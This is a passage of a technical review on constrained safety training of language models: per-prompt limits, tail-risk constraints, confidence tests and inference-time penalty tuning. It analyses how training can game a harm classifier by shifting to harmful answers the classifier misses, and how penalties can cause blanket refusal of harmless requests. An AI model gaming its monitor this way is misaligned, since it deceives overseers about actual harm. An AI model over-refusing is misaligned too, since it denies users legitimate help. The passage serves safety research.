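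Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further and give every training prompt its own limit. They use supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. For each harmful prompt, the probability of a refusal must stay above a threshold, and for each harmless prompt it must stay below another. Subject to those limits, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe one. If v_i is the amount by which prompt i misses its threshold, the loss includes

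a · max(0, v_i + λ_i/(2a))²,

where a is a constant and λ_i is the prompt's own multiplier, so the pressure goes to the hard prompts.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean constraint value among the worst 5% of test cases was 0.31 with an average limit and 0.09 with per-prompt limits. The model with per-prompt limits refused every held-out harmful prompt, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered the win rate by 9%. When Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit on a different task, ranking search passages, the largest violations hardly changed.

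But their constraint measures refusal rather than harm, so it works better for requests that the model should always refuse than for requests that deserve a careful answer. Per-prompt limits are also sensitive to labelling mistakes, because training will force the model to refuse a harmless prompt that someone marked as harmful. A relaxed version lets each prompt exceed its limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. In their tests, this kept the model closer to the original, but the share of responses that a Beaver cost model scored as harmless fell from 96% to 77%, and to 60% with a smaller penalty.

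### Removing the offset from very safe responses

With graded costs, separate limits still let very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a safe response costs −10 and a harmful one costs +5, so their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero.

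The RePO method replaces each cost c with max(0, c), which raises the average to 2.5 and puts the policy over the limit. The hinge penalty in CS-RLHF has the same form, but it applies to the batch average, after negative costs have already offset positive ones. RePO trains the policy on helpfulness alone for responses that score as safe, and on helpfulness minus the weighted cost for the rest of the batch.

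| Starting model and method | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The cost model in the second column also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's figures are better evidence. GPT-4's figures come partly from other prompts, which may explain why they are so much lower. RePO's gain in reward makes sense, since Safe RLHF keeps pushing a response's cost from −5 to −15 even if that makes the response less useful, whereas RePO does not.

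RePO's weight can only rise, by an amount proportional to the average of max(0, c), until it reaches a cap. A model that samples its text never gets that average to exactly zero, and the classifier's false alarms add to it. In a long enough run, the weight will therefore reach the cap, which is itself a fixed weight that the developer has to choose.

Control tasks provide similar evidence. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a budget for total cost per episode. When the limit applied to average cost, the car often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double. When they penalised only the cost above the budget, the expected excess fell almost to zero for a fairly small loss of reward.

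### Limiting the average of the worst responses

RePO treats a cost of 5 as exactly five times as bad as a cost of 1. A developer who cares mostly about the most severe responses can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the mean cost of the worst share of outcomes:

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from α to 1.

A share q of responses have a cost at or below Q(q). With α = 0.95, the formula averages the costs of the worst 5% of responses. If 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −4 and the other five have a cost of +6, the average cost is −3.5 and the CVaR is 6.

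A CVaR limit only helps when the cost measures severity. With a yes-or-no cost and a 1% harm rate, the worst 5% of responses contain all the harmful ones, so the CVaR is 0.2, and a CVaR limit of 0.2 is the same as a harm limit of 1%. Even with graded costs, the estimate is noisy, because the worst 5% of a batch of 512 is only about 26 responses. Some of those will be harmless responses that the classifier badly misjudged, and each has twenty times the influence it would have in an average over the whole batch.

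### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, treat CVaR as one case of a more general method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). A policy dominates the starting model in this sense if its cost is no higher at any quantile, so that its best, median and worst responses are all at least as safe as the starting model's. RAD requires

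∫ w(q) · max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q₀ belongs to the starting model, Q to the policy, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter. Equal weights treat all of them alike, weights on the top 5% correspond to CVaR, and exponential weights rise smoothly towards the worst responses. During training, a response earns credit for each quantile of the policy's costs that it stays at or below, which the algorithm adds to its reward.

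The formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose the starting model always scores 0, and the new policy scores −12 on 90% of its responses and +20 on the other 10%. With equal weights, the left side is 10.8, so the policy satisfies κ = 10 even though its worst responses are far more harmful than before. Its average score is −8.8, which would fail a limit of −10 on the average. RAD's constraint with equal weights is therefore looser than the average limit it is meant to improve on.

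Chittepu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ only if the policy is nowhere worse than the starting model. If it is worse anywhere, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the weighted size of the deterioration. They report that this deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges. A developer could measure it directly or add a second constraint to limit it.

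They trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at an average limit of −10, using three seeds. The training cost model judged 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses:

| RAD weights | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
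| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 39.8% | similar |
| One quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 31.8% | lower |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 24.9% | lower |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 19.9% | similar |

Equal weights did not improve results, as expected from the formula. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but a lower cost among its worst responses and more safe responses overall, which is the trade-off a tail limit should produce. Exponential weights gave nearly the same share of safe responses without the CVaR version's loss in helpfulness, so they look like the better default. On HarmBench, only the exponential version beat Safe RLHF by more than the variation between seeds.

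Controlling a single quantile performed worst, and its results varied the most. The method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets developers set targets at several quantiles at once, which should control more of the distribution.

### How many samples a low limit needs

All these limits depend on estimates, and rare harm is hard to estimate. Suppose reviewers read n random responses and find none harmful. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p for which such a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

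(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

So 300 clean responses give an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each harmful response that turns up raises the requirement:

| Harmful responses found | Sample for a bound of 1% | Sample for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

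These are the smallest samples that can pass, and a good policy will often fail with them. A policy with a true harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 responses with no harmful ones. A sample of 2,000 responses can include up to 12 harmful ones and still show that the rate is below 1%, and the same policy will produce 12 or fewer about 80% of the time.

Setting a separate limit for each category of harm requires more test responses. For 95% confidence that the harm rates in all 14 Safe RLHF categories are below 1%, a simple correction for multiple tests requires 561 responses per category, none of them harmful, or 7,854 in total.

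### Accepting a policy only if it passes a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a bound into the procedure. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It then trains a policy, scores its responses to the held-out prompts, and accepts the policy only if

mean cost + t · s/√n ≤ d,

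where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of held-out responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample). Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. The probability of accepting a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, which is 10% in this case.

To make the model likely to pass the test on held-out responses, training uses a stricter constraint, mean cost + K·s ≤ d, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and d is the limit. K is the sum of a term for the batch size, which Chittepu and colleagues multiply by 4, and a term for the size of the held-out sample, which they multiply by 2. With batches of 512 and 4,000 held-out responses, K is about 0.27. If the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is −9, the mean cost in training must be at most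 about −11.7.

A developer could get much the same effect by choosing a fixed margin of 2.7, which tightens the limit to −11.7, and training with an ordinary multiplier. Both methods keep the policy far enough from the original limit that sampling error doesn't push it over. The confidence-based margin grows when harm scores vary more and shrinks as samples increase. A fixed margin is simpler and can also allow for errors that more samples don't reduce, such as a classifier that understates harm by three points. A cautious developer would add an allowance for classifier bias to the confidence bound.

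The paper compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in a single trial at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. But training with a multiplier moves the model toward the exact limit, so it will often finish slightly above it. Safe RLHF trained with a fixed margin would have been a fairer comparison.

In 30 further trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. The formula for clean samples then puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

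The stricter limit did not visibly reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain probably comes from differences between training runs.

The t-test is unreliable when harm is rare. If none of 300 responses is flagged, s is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, while the correct bound is 1%. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it would take about 15,000 unflagged responses to establish a 1% bound. For yes-or-no labels, the exact calculation in the previous table is better than either.

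The 10% also applies to only one test. A developer who trains five unsafe policies and tests each on fresh data may have up to a 41% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same held-out prompts is worse, because the developer starts choosing policies that happen to do well on those prompts.

Every guarantee in this section holds only for the tested distribution of prompts. If self-harm prompts in the opening example rose from 3% to 10% of traffic, the same policy's harm rate would go from 1% to about 2.4%. Separate limits for each category would still hold after that change, but not after a change in what people ask within a category.

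The guarantees also cover only the classifier's score, not actual harm. HC-RLHF trained its cost model only on rankings, without the harmful and harmless labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average score below zero therefore doesn't correspond to any particular harm rate, even when the bound holds with high confidence. Only human review of a sample of responses can show how the score relates to actual harm.

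### Changing the limit after training

The language-model methods covered so far all fix the limit during training. This is inconvenient if the same model serves a medical service and a general assistant, which may need different limits, or if the rules change. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applies the limit without changing the model's weights. It samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts, scores them for reward r and harm c, and finds the multiplier λ by binary search on the same one-variable function that one-shot dualisation uses. For each user's prompt, the system then generates N responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

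Suppose there are three candidates with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and harm scores of 4, 1 and 0. With λ = 0 the system returns the first, with λ = 0.6 the second, and with λ = 2 the third. To change the limit, the developer only has to search for a new λ using scores they already have. This takes so little compute that they could also keep a separate λ for each category, provided the system can recognise a prompt's category.

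The theory describes sampling from the closed-form solution, and choosing the best of N responses only approximates that. Even so, in tests on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, the average cost was above the limit when the weight was smaller than the calibrated one and below it when the weight was larger. The theory matches less closely for methods that steer the model token by token, and the paper treats λ as a heuristic for them. Choosing among N responses also takes about N times the computation per answer, and it can't help when all N are harmful.

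Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and LARA came close to SafeDPO. Beaver models scored the responses as much less harmful when λ rose from 0 to 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed, even at λ = 2. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgment of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That's plausible, but the reduction in harm still lacks independent confirmation, because the Beaver models and LARA's own cost model were trained on closely related data and may make the same mistakes.

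The calibrated λ is only right for prompts like those in the calibration set. The paper suggests resampling that set many times, computing λ for each resample, and using a value near the top of the range. This protects against an unlucky draw of prompts, but not against kinds of prompts missing from the set.

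## How training lowers the harm score without lowering harm

Every method so far steers the policy by the harm classifier's score. That works as long as low-scoring responses are harmless, but training favours whatever scores well, so it can produce harmful responses that score low. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

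### Where the probability goes

Fix the multiplier λ and take a single prompt. Training maximises the policy's average of

r(y) − λ·c(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now move a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The objective rises if this expression is larger for A than for B. At the best policy no such move can help, so the expression has the same value for every response. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

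π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λ·c(y))/β) / Z.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves this result for a whole distribution of prompts. The penalty reduces the probability of a harmful answer only if the classifier gives that answer a positive cost. A refusal has a cost of zero, and so does a harmful answer that the classifier misses, so λ drops out when we compare the two:

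π*(missed)/π*(refusal) = π₀(missed)/π₀(refusal) · exp((r(missed) − r(refusal))/β).

No penalty weight changes this ratio. If the reward model prefers the harmful answer, training raises the ratio exponentially in the reward gap.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the starting policy's responses to harmful prompts are refusals, 38% are harmful answers that the classifier flags, and 2% are harmful answers that it misses. Harmful answers get a reward of 3 and refusals get 0. Flagged answers get a harm score of 1, all other responses get 0, and β = 1.

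At λ = 5, training multiplies the flagged share by exp(−2), or 0.14, and the missed share by exp(3), or 20. The three shares become 0.60, 0.051 and 0.402, which are then divided by their total of 1.053.

| Policy | Refusals | Flagged harm | Missed harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 38% | 2% | 40% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 7% | 88% | 5% | 93% |
| Trained, λ = 5 | 57% | 5% | 38% | 43% |
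| Trained, λ = 10 | 60% | 0.03% | 40% | 40% |

At λ = 5, measured harm falls from 38% to 5%, while true harm rises from 40% to 43%. At λ = 10, the classifier flags almost nothing, but 40% of the answers are still harmful.

The penalty keeps true harm below the 93% that training on reward alone would have produced. But the ratio of refusals to missed harm is about 60 to 40 at every λ, so for every 100 flagged answers the penalty removes, the policy gives about 60 more refusals and 40 more harmful answers that the classifier misses.

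The classifier caught 95% of the starting policy's harmful answers but catches only 11% of the trained policy's. Correcting for its known error rate doesn't reveal the problem, because the correction uses the 95% figure and raises the measured harm rate only from 4.9% to 5.1%.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this either. The policy at λ = 5 is only about 1 nat from the starting policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms). Moving probability to an answer that already appears 2% of the time adds little KL divergence.

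### What the example depends on

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. All figures are for λ = 10.

| Change to the example | True harm |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Missed answers earn a reward of 1 instead of 3 | 8% |
| Missed answers start at 0.2% instead of 2% | 6% |
| β is 3 instead of 1 | 13% |
| β is 0.5 instead of 1 | 93% |
| A tenth of the starting responses are safe answers with a reward of 3 | 14% |
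| Missed answers score 0.4 instead of 0 | 1% |
| The classifier misses a random 5% of harmful answers | 0.1% |

The two most important assumptions are that training can find the missed answers and that they are as rewarding as the flagged ones.

Training can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. If one response in a million is a harmful answer that the classifier misses, a run with 1,024 responses per batch will produce one about every thousand batches. Once the policy has written some, a weak KL penalty does little to stop training from making them more common. If these answers earn 3 more reward than refusals, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies their share relative to refusals by about 20 when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and by about 10¹³ when β is 0.1.

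The reward for harmful answers that the classifier misses depends on why it misses them. If it misses only vague or garbled answers, they are probably less useful, and the reward model should score them lower than the harmful answers the classifier catches. If it reacts to alarming words, as Pandit and colleagues suspect of the Safe RLHF cost model, the same instructions in blander words could pass the classifier and be just as useful.

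The original example and the last row of the table show that equally accurate classifiers can differ in how exploitable they are. In both, the classifier catches 95% of the starting policy's harmful answers. If its errors are random, every harmful answer has the same expected harm score, 0.95, so the policy can't lower its score by switching to a different kind of harmful answer. If its errors are consistent, the policy can switch to the kinds the classifier misses. Most trained classifiers make consistent errors because they give the same text the same score every time.

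### When a heavier penalty increases harm

Raising λ never increases true harm in the example, but this isn't guaranteed in general. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that, as λ rises, the average cost on a prompt falls at a rate of Var(c)/β, which can't be negative. The same calculation for true harm h, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, gives a rate of Cov(h, c)/β. A heavier penalty therefore reduces true harm only while the classifier's scores correlate positively with harm in the current policy's responses.

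That correlation can reverse when most flags are false alarms. Suppose that on some sensitive but legitimate question, 90% of the starting policy's responses are sound answers that the classifier wrongly flags, 8% are refusals, and 2% are harmful answers that it misses. With the same rewards and β = 1, training without a penalty leaves harm at about 2%, but training with λ = 10 raises it to 83%, because the penalty removes the sound answers and the reward model scores the missed harmful answers above refusals.

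### Refusing everything

Training can also lower the harm score by making the policy refuse. The score is then accurate, because a refusal is harmless in the sense the classifier measures. Developers usually want the policy to refuse harmful prompts.

The penalty can make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose the starting policy answers a harmless question 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, with the same rewards as before, and the classifier wrongly flags every answer. Training without a penalty lowers the refusal rate to 0.3%, while training with λ = 10 raises it to 98%. In the closed form, this happens only on prompts whose good answers the classifier flags as harmful. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to refuse these prompts can make it refuse others too.

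Missed harm and blanket refusal are detected in different ways. Missed harm leaves the true harm rate above the measured one, so finding it requires checking the responses that the classifier passed. Blanket refusal lowers both rates and shows up as lost helpfulness on harmless prompts. Raising the reward for answering discourages refusal, but in the formula above it also raises the ratio of missed harm to refusals. A developer who responds to over-refusal by giving helpfulness more weight on every prompt may therefore get more missed harm.

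### Evidence from general reward models

Researchers have studied Goodhart's law mostly with models that score general quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against them. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

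With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the change in gold score under reinforcement learning by

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). If the fit holds that far, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher.

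Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score stops tracking quality, because noise alone can't explain it. If the learned score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. With equal variances, expected quality would rise by half as much as the score. The worked example doesn't depend on unfamiliar responses, because its classifier already misses some of the starting policy's harmful answers. Unfamiliar responses would add more misses.

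They also varied the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the model stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score was no better at the same distance from that point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model show much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to such methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain.

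Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving beyond about log(pM) nats can't raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

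Developers often respond by collecting new preferences on the trained policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Dai and colleagues did this with their cost model in each of three rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the general approach over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at those distances, but some overoptimisation remained. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

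Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they reset the policy to the original model at the start of each round and trained the reward model on all the data so far. When they continued from the previous round's policy, early overoptimisation was hard to undo. A policy that has learned to exploit a harm classifier may likewise keep doing so, at least for a while, after the developer improves the classifier.

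None of these four studies tested a harm classifier, and three used another reward model as the ground truth. A harm limit should also reduce exploitation, because the multiplier stops rising once the measured harm rate meets the limit, whereas developers usually maximise a reward without end. These results make classifier exploitation plausible, but a developer can't use them to predict how much will occur under a harm limit.

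### Evidence from harm classifiers

The most direct test used people in place of a trained policy. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) asked 50 people to edit toxic online comments. They edited some without help, then others with a tool that showed a toxicity classifier's score as they typed and suggested words that would lower it. The classifier flagged 9.9% of the unaided edits and 2.4% of the aided ones. But a separate group who compared the edits rated the aided ones as more toxic on average. Both kinds of edit preserved the original meaning about equally often.

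One participant's experiments suggest how a harm score can fall without harm falling. The classifier scored an affectionate sentence with a swear word in it as 100% toxic, and a politely worded wish that someone would die in their sleep as 2% toxic. By the usual measure it was still a good classifier, since it would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Everyone did the unaided edits first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier and the human raters disagreed about which edits were better.

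An older study of language models, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), gives more reassuring evidence. It reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering its internal states. Across the methods, human-rated toxicity fell along with the score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier.

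Their methods optimize against a classifier much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. The output filter, for example, chose among at most four samples, so it could make a response at most four times as likely as before. In the worked example, that limit would keep missed harm at or below 8%. They also filtered outputs with one classifier and evaluated them with another, so the second could still catch a harmful response that the first missed.

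Toxicity scores tracked harm less closely as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the high scores. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Little true harm was left among the flagged outputs, so a heavier penalty would mostly have removed harmless text. Welbl and colleagues concluded that lowering the score further might not reduce toxicity as people judge it.

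Safe RLHF also suggests that exploitation does not always outweigh real reductions in harm. Human raters found far fewer harmful answers after training, even though the policy had trained against a learned cost model throughout. Retraining that model between rounds may have helped, but the experiment included no run without retraining for comparison.

The concern also applies to other monitors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that models trained against monitors can learn misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

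### When exploitation is unavoidable

In theory, an imperfect score is almost always exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The starting and trained policies in the worked example are such a pair. At λ = 5, average reward minus five times measured harm rises from −0.70 for the starting policy to 1.05 for the trained one, while average reward minus five times true harm falls from −0.80 to −0.86.

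The paper proves that such a pair of policies exists whenever three conditions hold: developers can vary the policy's probabilities continuously, neither function gives every policy the same value, and the two functions don't rank all policies identically. The proof compares the functions' gradients, the directions in which each rises fastest. If the directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy can improve one function and worsen the other. If they agree everywhere, the functions must rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds when developers consider only nearly optimal policies.

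A finite set of policies can be an exception, because for almost any such set, some imperfect score never reverses a ranking. A developer choosing among five saved checkpoints could therefore have a classifier that ranks all five correctly, even though it would fail on other policies. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular classifier will rank them correctly.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large a reversal is or whether training will reach it, and a tiny reversal hardly matters. The paper gives a relaxed definition that ignores small reversals, but the guarantee that comes with it concerns errors in predicting how an environment responds to actions, and training on single prompts involves no such predictions. A simple bound does apply. If the measured and true objectives differ by at most η for every policy, then the measured objective can't be more than η higher for one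 policy than for another while the true objective is more than η lower. But the two objectives would differ by λ for a policy that always wrote harmful answers the classifier missed, so η can't be smaller than λ, however accurate the classifier was on the starting policy.

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average score but less than 0.1 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can thus gain a large reward with almost no KL penalty and no improvement in quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty instead makes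 true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. The scores of a harm classifier that outputs a probability can't have heavy tails, because a model can never gain more than λ by fooling it. Raw cost scores have no lower bound, so extreme negative scores are a possible weakness.

In the worked example, the score is bounded, but training still fails to lower harm because the classifier's errors aren't independent of harm. Its only error is to score some harmful answers as harmless. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and it clearly doesn't hold for a classifier that misses particular kinds of harm.

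### Whether a barrier makes exploitation worse

Unlike a hinge, a barrier penalises flagged responses even when the policy is within the limit, which suggests that it encourages more exploitation. The argument that follows is based on the closed form, and none of the experiments on penalties described so far compares missed harm under a barrier and a hinge.

Suppose training on reward alone leads to a measured harm rate of 1%, and the limit is 5%. The limit doesn't bind, so a hinge adds no penalty and a multiplier falls to zero. Neither then favours harmful answers the classifier misses over ones it flags. A log barrier does, even inside the limit, but a developer can keep this pressure small by choosing a large t. With β = 1, a barrier with t = 7 makes flagged answers about 18 times less likely relative to missed ones, while with t = 100 the factor is about 1.3.

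When the limit binds, all three penalties exert pressure, since the multiplier stays positive at the limit and a sufficiently heavy hinge has the same optimum. In the worked example with a 5% limit:

| Penalty | Equivalent λ | Flagged harm | Missed harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier or hinge | 4.98 | 5.0% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
| Log barrier, t = 7 | 5.7 | 2.5% | 39.1% | 41.6% |

The barrier produces slightly more missed harm but less harm overall, because some of the flagged answers it removes become refusals. It would increase total harm only if most of the classifier's flags had become false alarms. The classifier also flags only 6% of the harmful answers that remain under the barrier, compared with 12% under the other penalties.

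A multiplier has a different weakness, because it can fall either when the policy becomes safer or when the policy finds harmful answers that the classifier misses. In this example, if the classifier missed nothing, the multiplier would settle at 5.54 and true harm would be 5%. Because the policy replaces some flagged answers with missed ones, a multiplier of 4.98 is enough to meet the limit, and true harm is 43%.

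At the optimum, the shape of the penalty affects the policy only through the weight it places on flagged answers. If a developer adjusts the limits so that a barrier, a hinge and a multiplier all give the same measured harm rate, the closed form gives the same policy for all three. The policies could still differ in a real run, where a penalty that is active for longer gives training more time to find harmful answers that the classifier misses. In the hinge experiment by Pandit and colleagues, human evaluators judged most of the trained policy's answers to jailbreak prompts safe despite the heavy penalty, which is some evidence that strong pressure need not produce a policy that gives mostly harmful answers the classifier misses.

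## Checking that harm has fallen and not only the harm score

A policy that exploits its harm classifier can have the same measured harm rate as one that has become safer. To tell them apart, developers need measures that training didn't optimise. They can start with a second classifier, which takes the least effort, then have people review a sample of outputs, check how often the policy refuses harmless prompts, and test it on new kinds of prompts. They can repeat these checks at several checkpoints.

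### A classifier that training did not use

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training experiment with this kind of comparison. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and used a Qwen3Guard model of the same size as the harm classifier. They set no harm limit and used no multiplier. Instead they compared two rewards:

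- Guard only: a response earns 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise.
- Hybrid: a response earns its score from a separate helpfulness model, but an unsafe response can earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5.

All the training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, some of them disguised. The team kept only prompts for which the starting model had given both safe and unsafe answers in eight attempts. They tested the trained policy on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts from the same collection. They graded its answers with WildGuard and a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid relying on the classifier it had trained against.

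| Model | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals (WildGuard) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct answers, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct answers, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With reasoning, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
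| With reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

With the guard's verdict as the only reward, the model learned to refuse. Two independent evaluators gave it nearly perfect safety scores, probably correctly, so a third would not have revealed the problem. The model still answered ordinary questions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only one point without reasoning, and its mathematics scores barely changed. The hybrid reward raised the win rate, but with reasoning it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

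### Which prompts the refusal column covers

The Qwen Team doesn't state which prompts the refusal rates refer to. If they refer to the 210 benign prompts, which would be the natural choice, they can't come from one response per prompt, because no whole number of refusals out of 210 gives 5.3%, 6.5% or 96.6%. Eleven refusals, for example, are 5.2% and twelve are 5.7%. An average over five responses per benign prompt would fit all six figures. A single response to each of the 2,000 harmful prompts, or to each of all 2,210 prompts, would also fit.

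If the column covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model without reasoning refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 134 benign ones. The hybrid model's 5.3% would then be about 117 refusals, which could include more than half of the benign prompts. If the column covers only harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal. The hybrid model's 5.3% is evidence that it rarely refuses harmless requests only if the column covers benign prompts alone.

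### Strictness or exploitation

When the model answered without reasoning, the hybrid reward cut unsafe answers from 35.3% to 1.9% by WildGuard's labels, a fall of 95%. By the Qwen3-235B judge's labels, they fell 74%, from 52.5% to 13.5%. An earlier version of that judge helped label the guard's training data, so the judge and the guard may miss some of the same harm. That would lower the judge's count of unsafe answers, but its count was still higher than WildGuard's.

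The gap could arise without exploitation, because a stricter evaluator will often record a smaller percentage fall. The judge flagged 17 percentage points more than WildGuard before training and only 12 points more afterwards.

By a rough calculation, strictness could account for part of the difference between 1.9% and 13.5%, but not all of it. The calculation assumes that the harmfulness of responses follows a normal curve, that each evaluator flags everything above its own cut-off, and that training shifts the curve without changing its shape. WildGuard's two figures then give the size of the shift, which implies that the judge should flag about 5% of the trained model's answers, but it flagged 13.5%.

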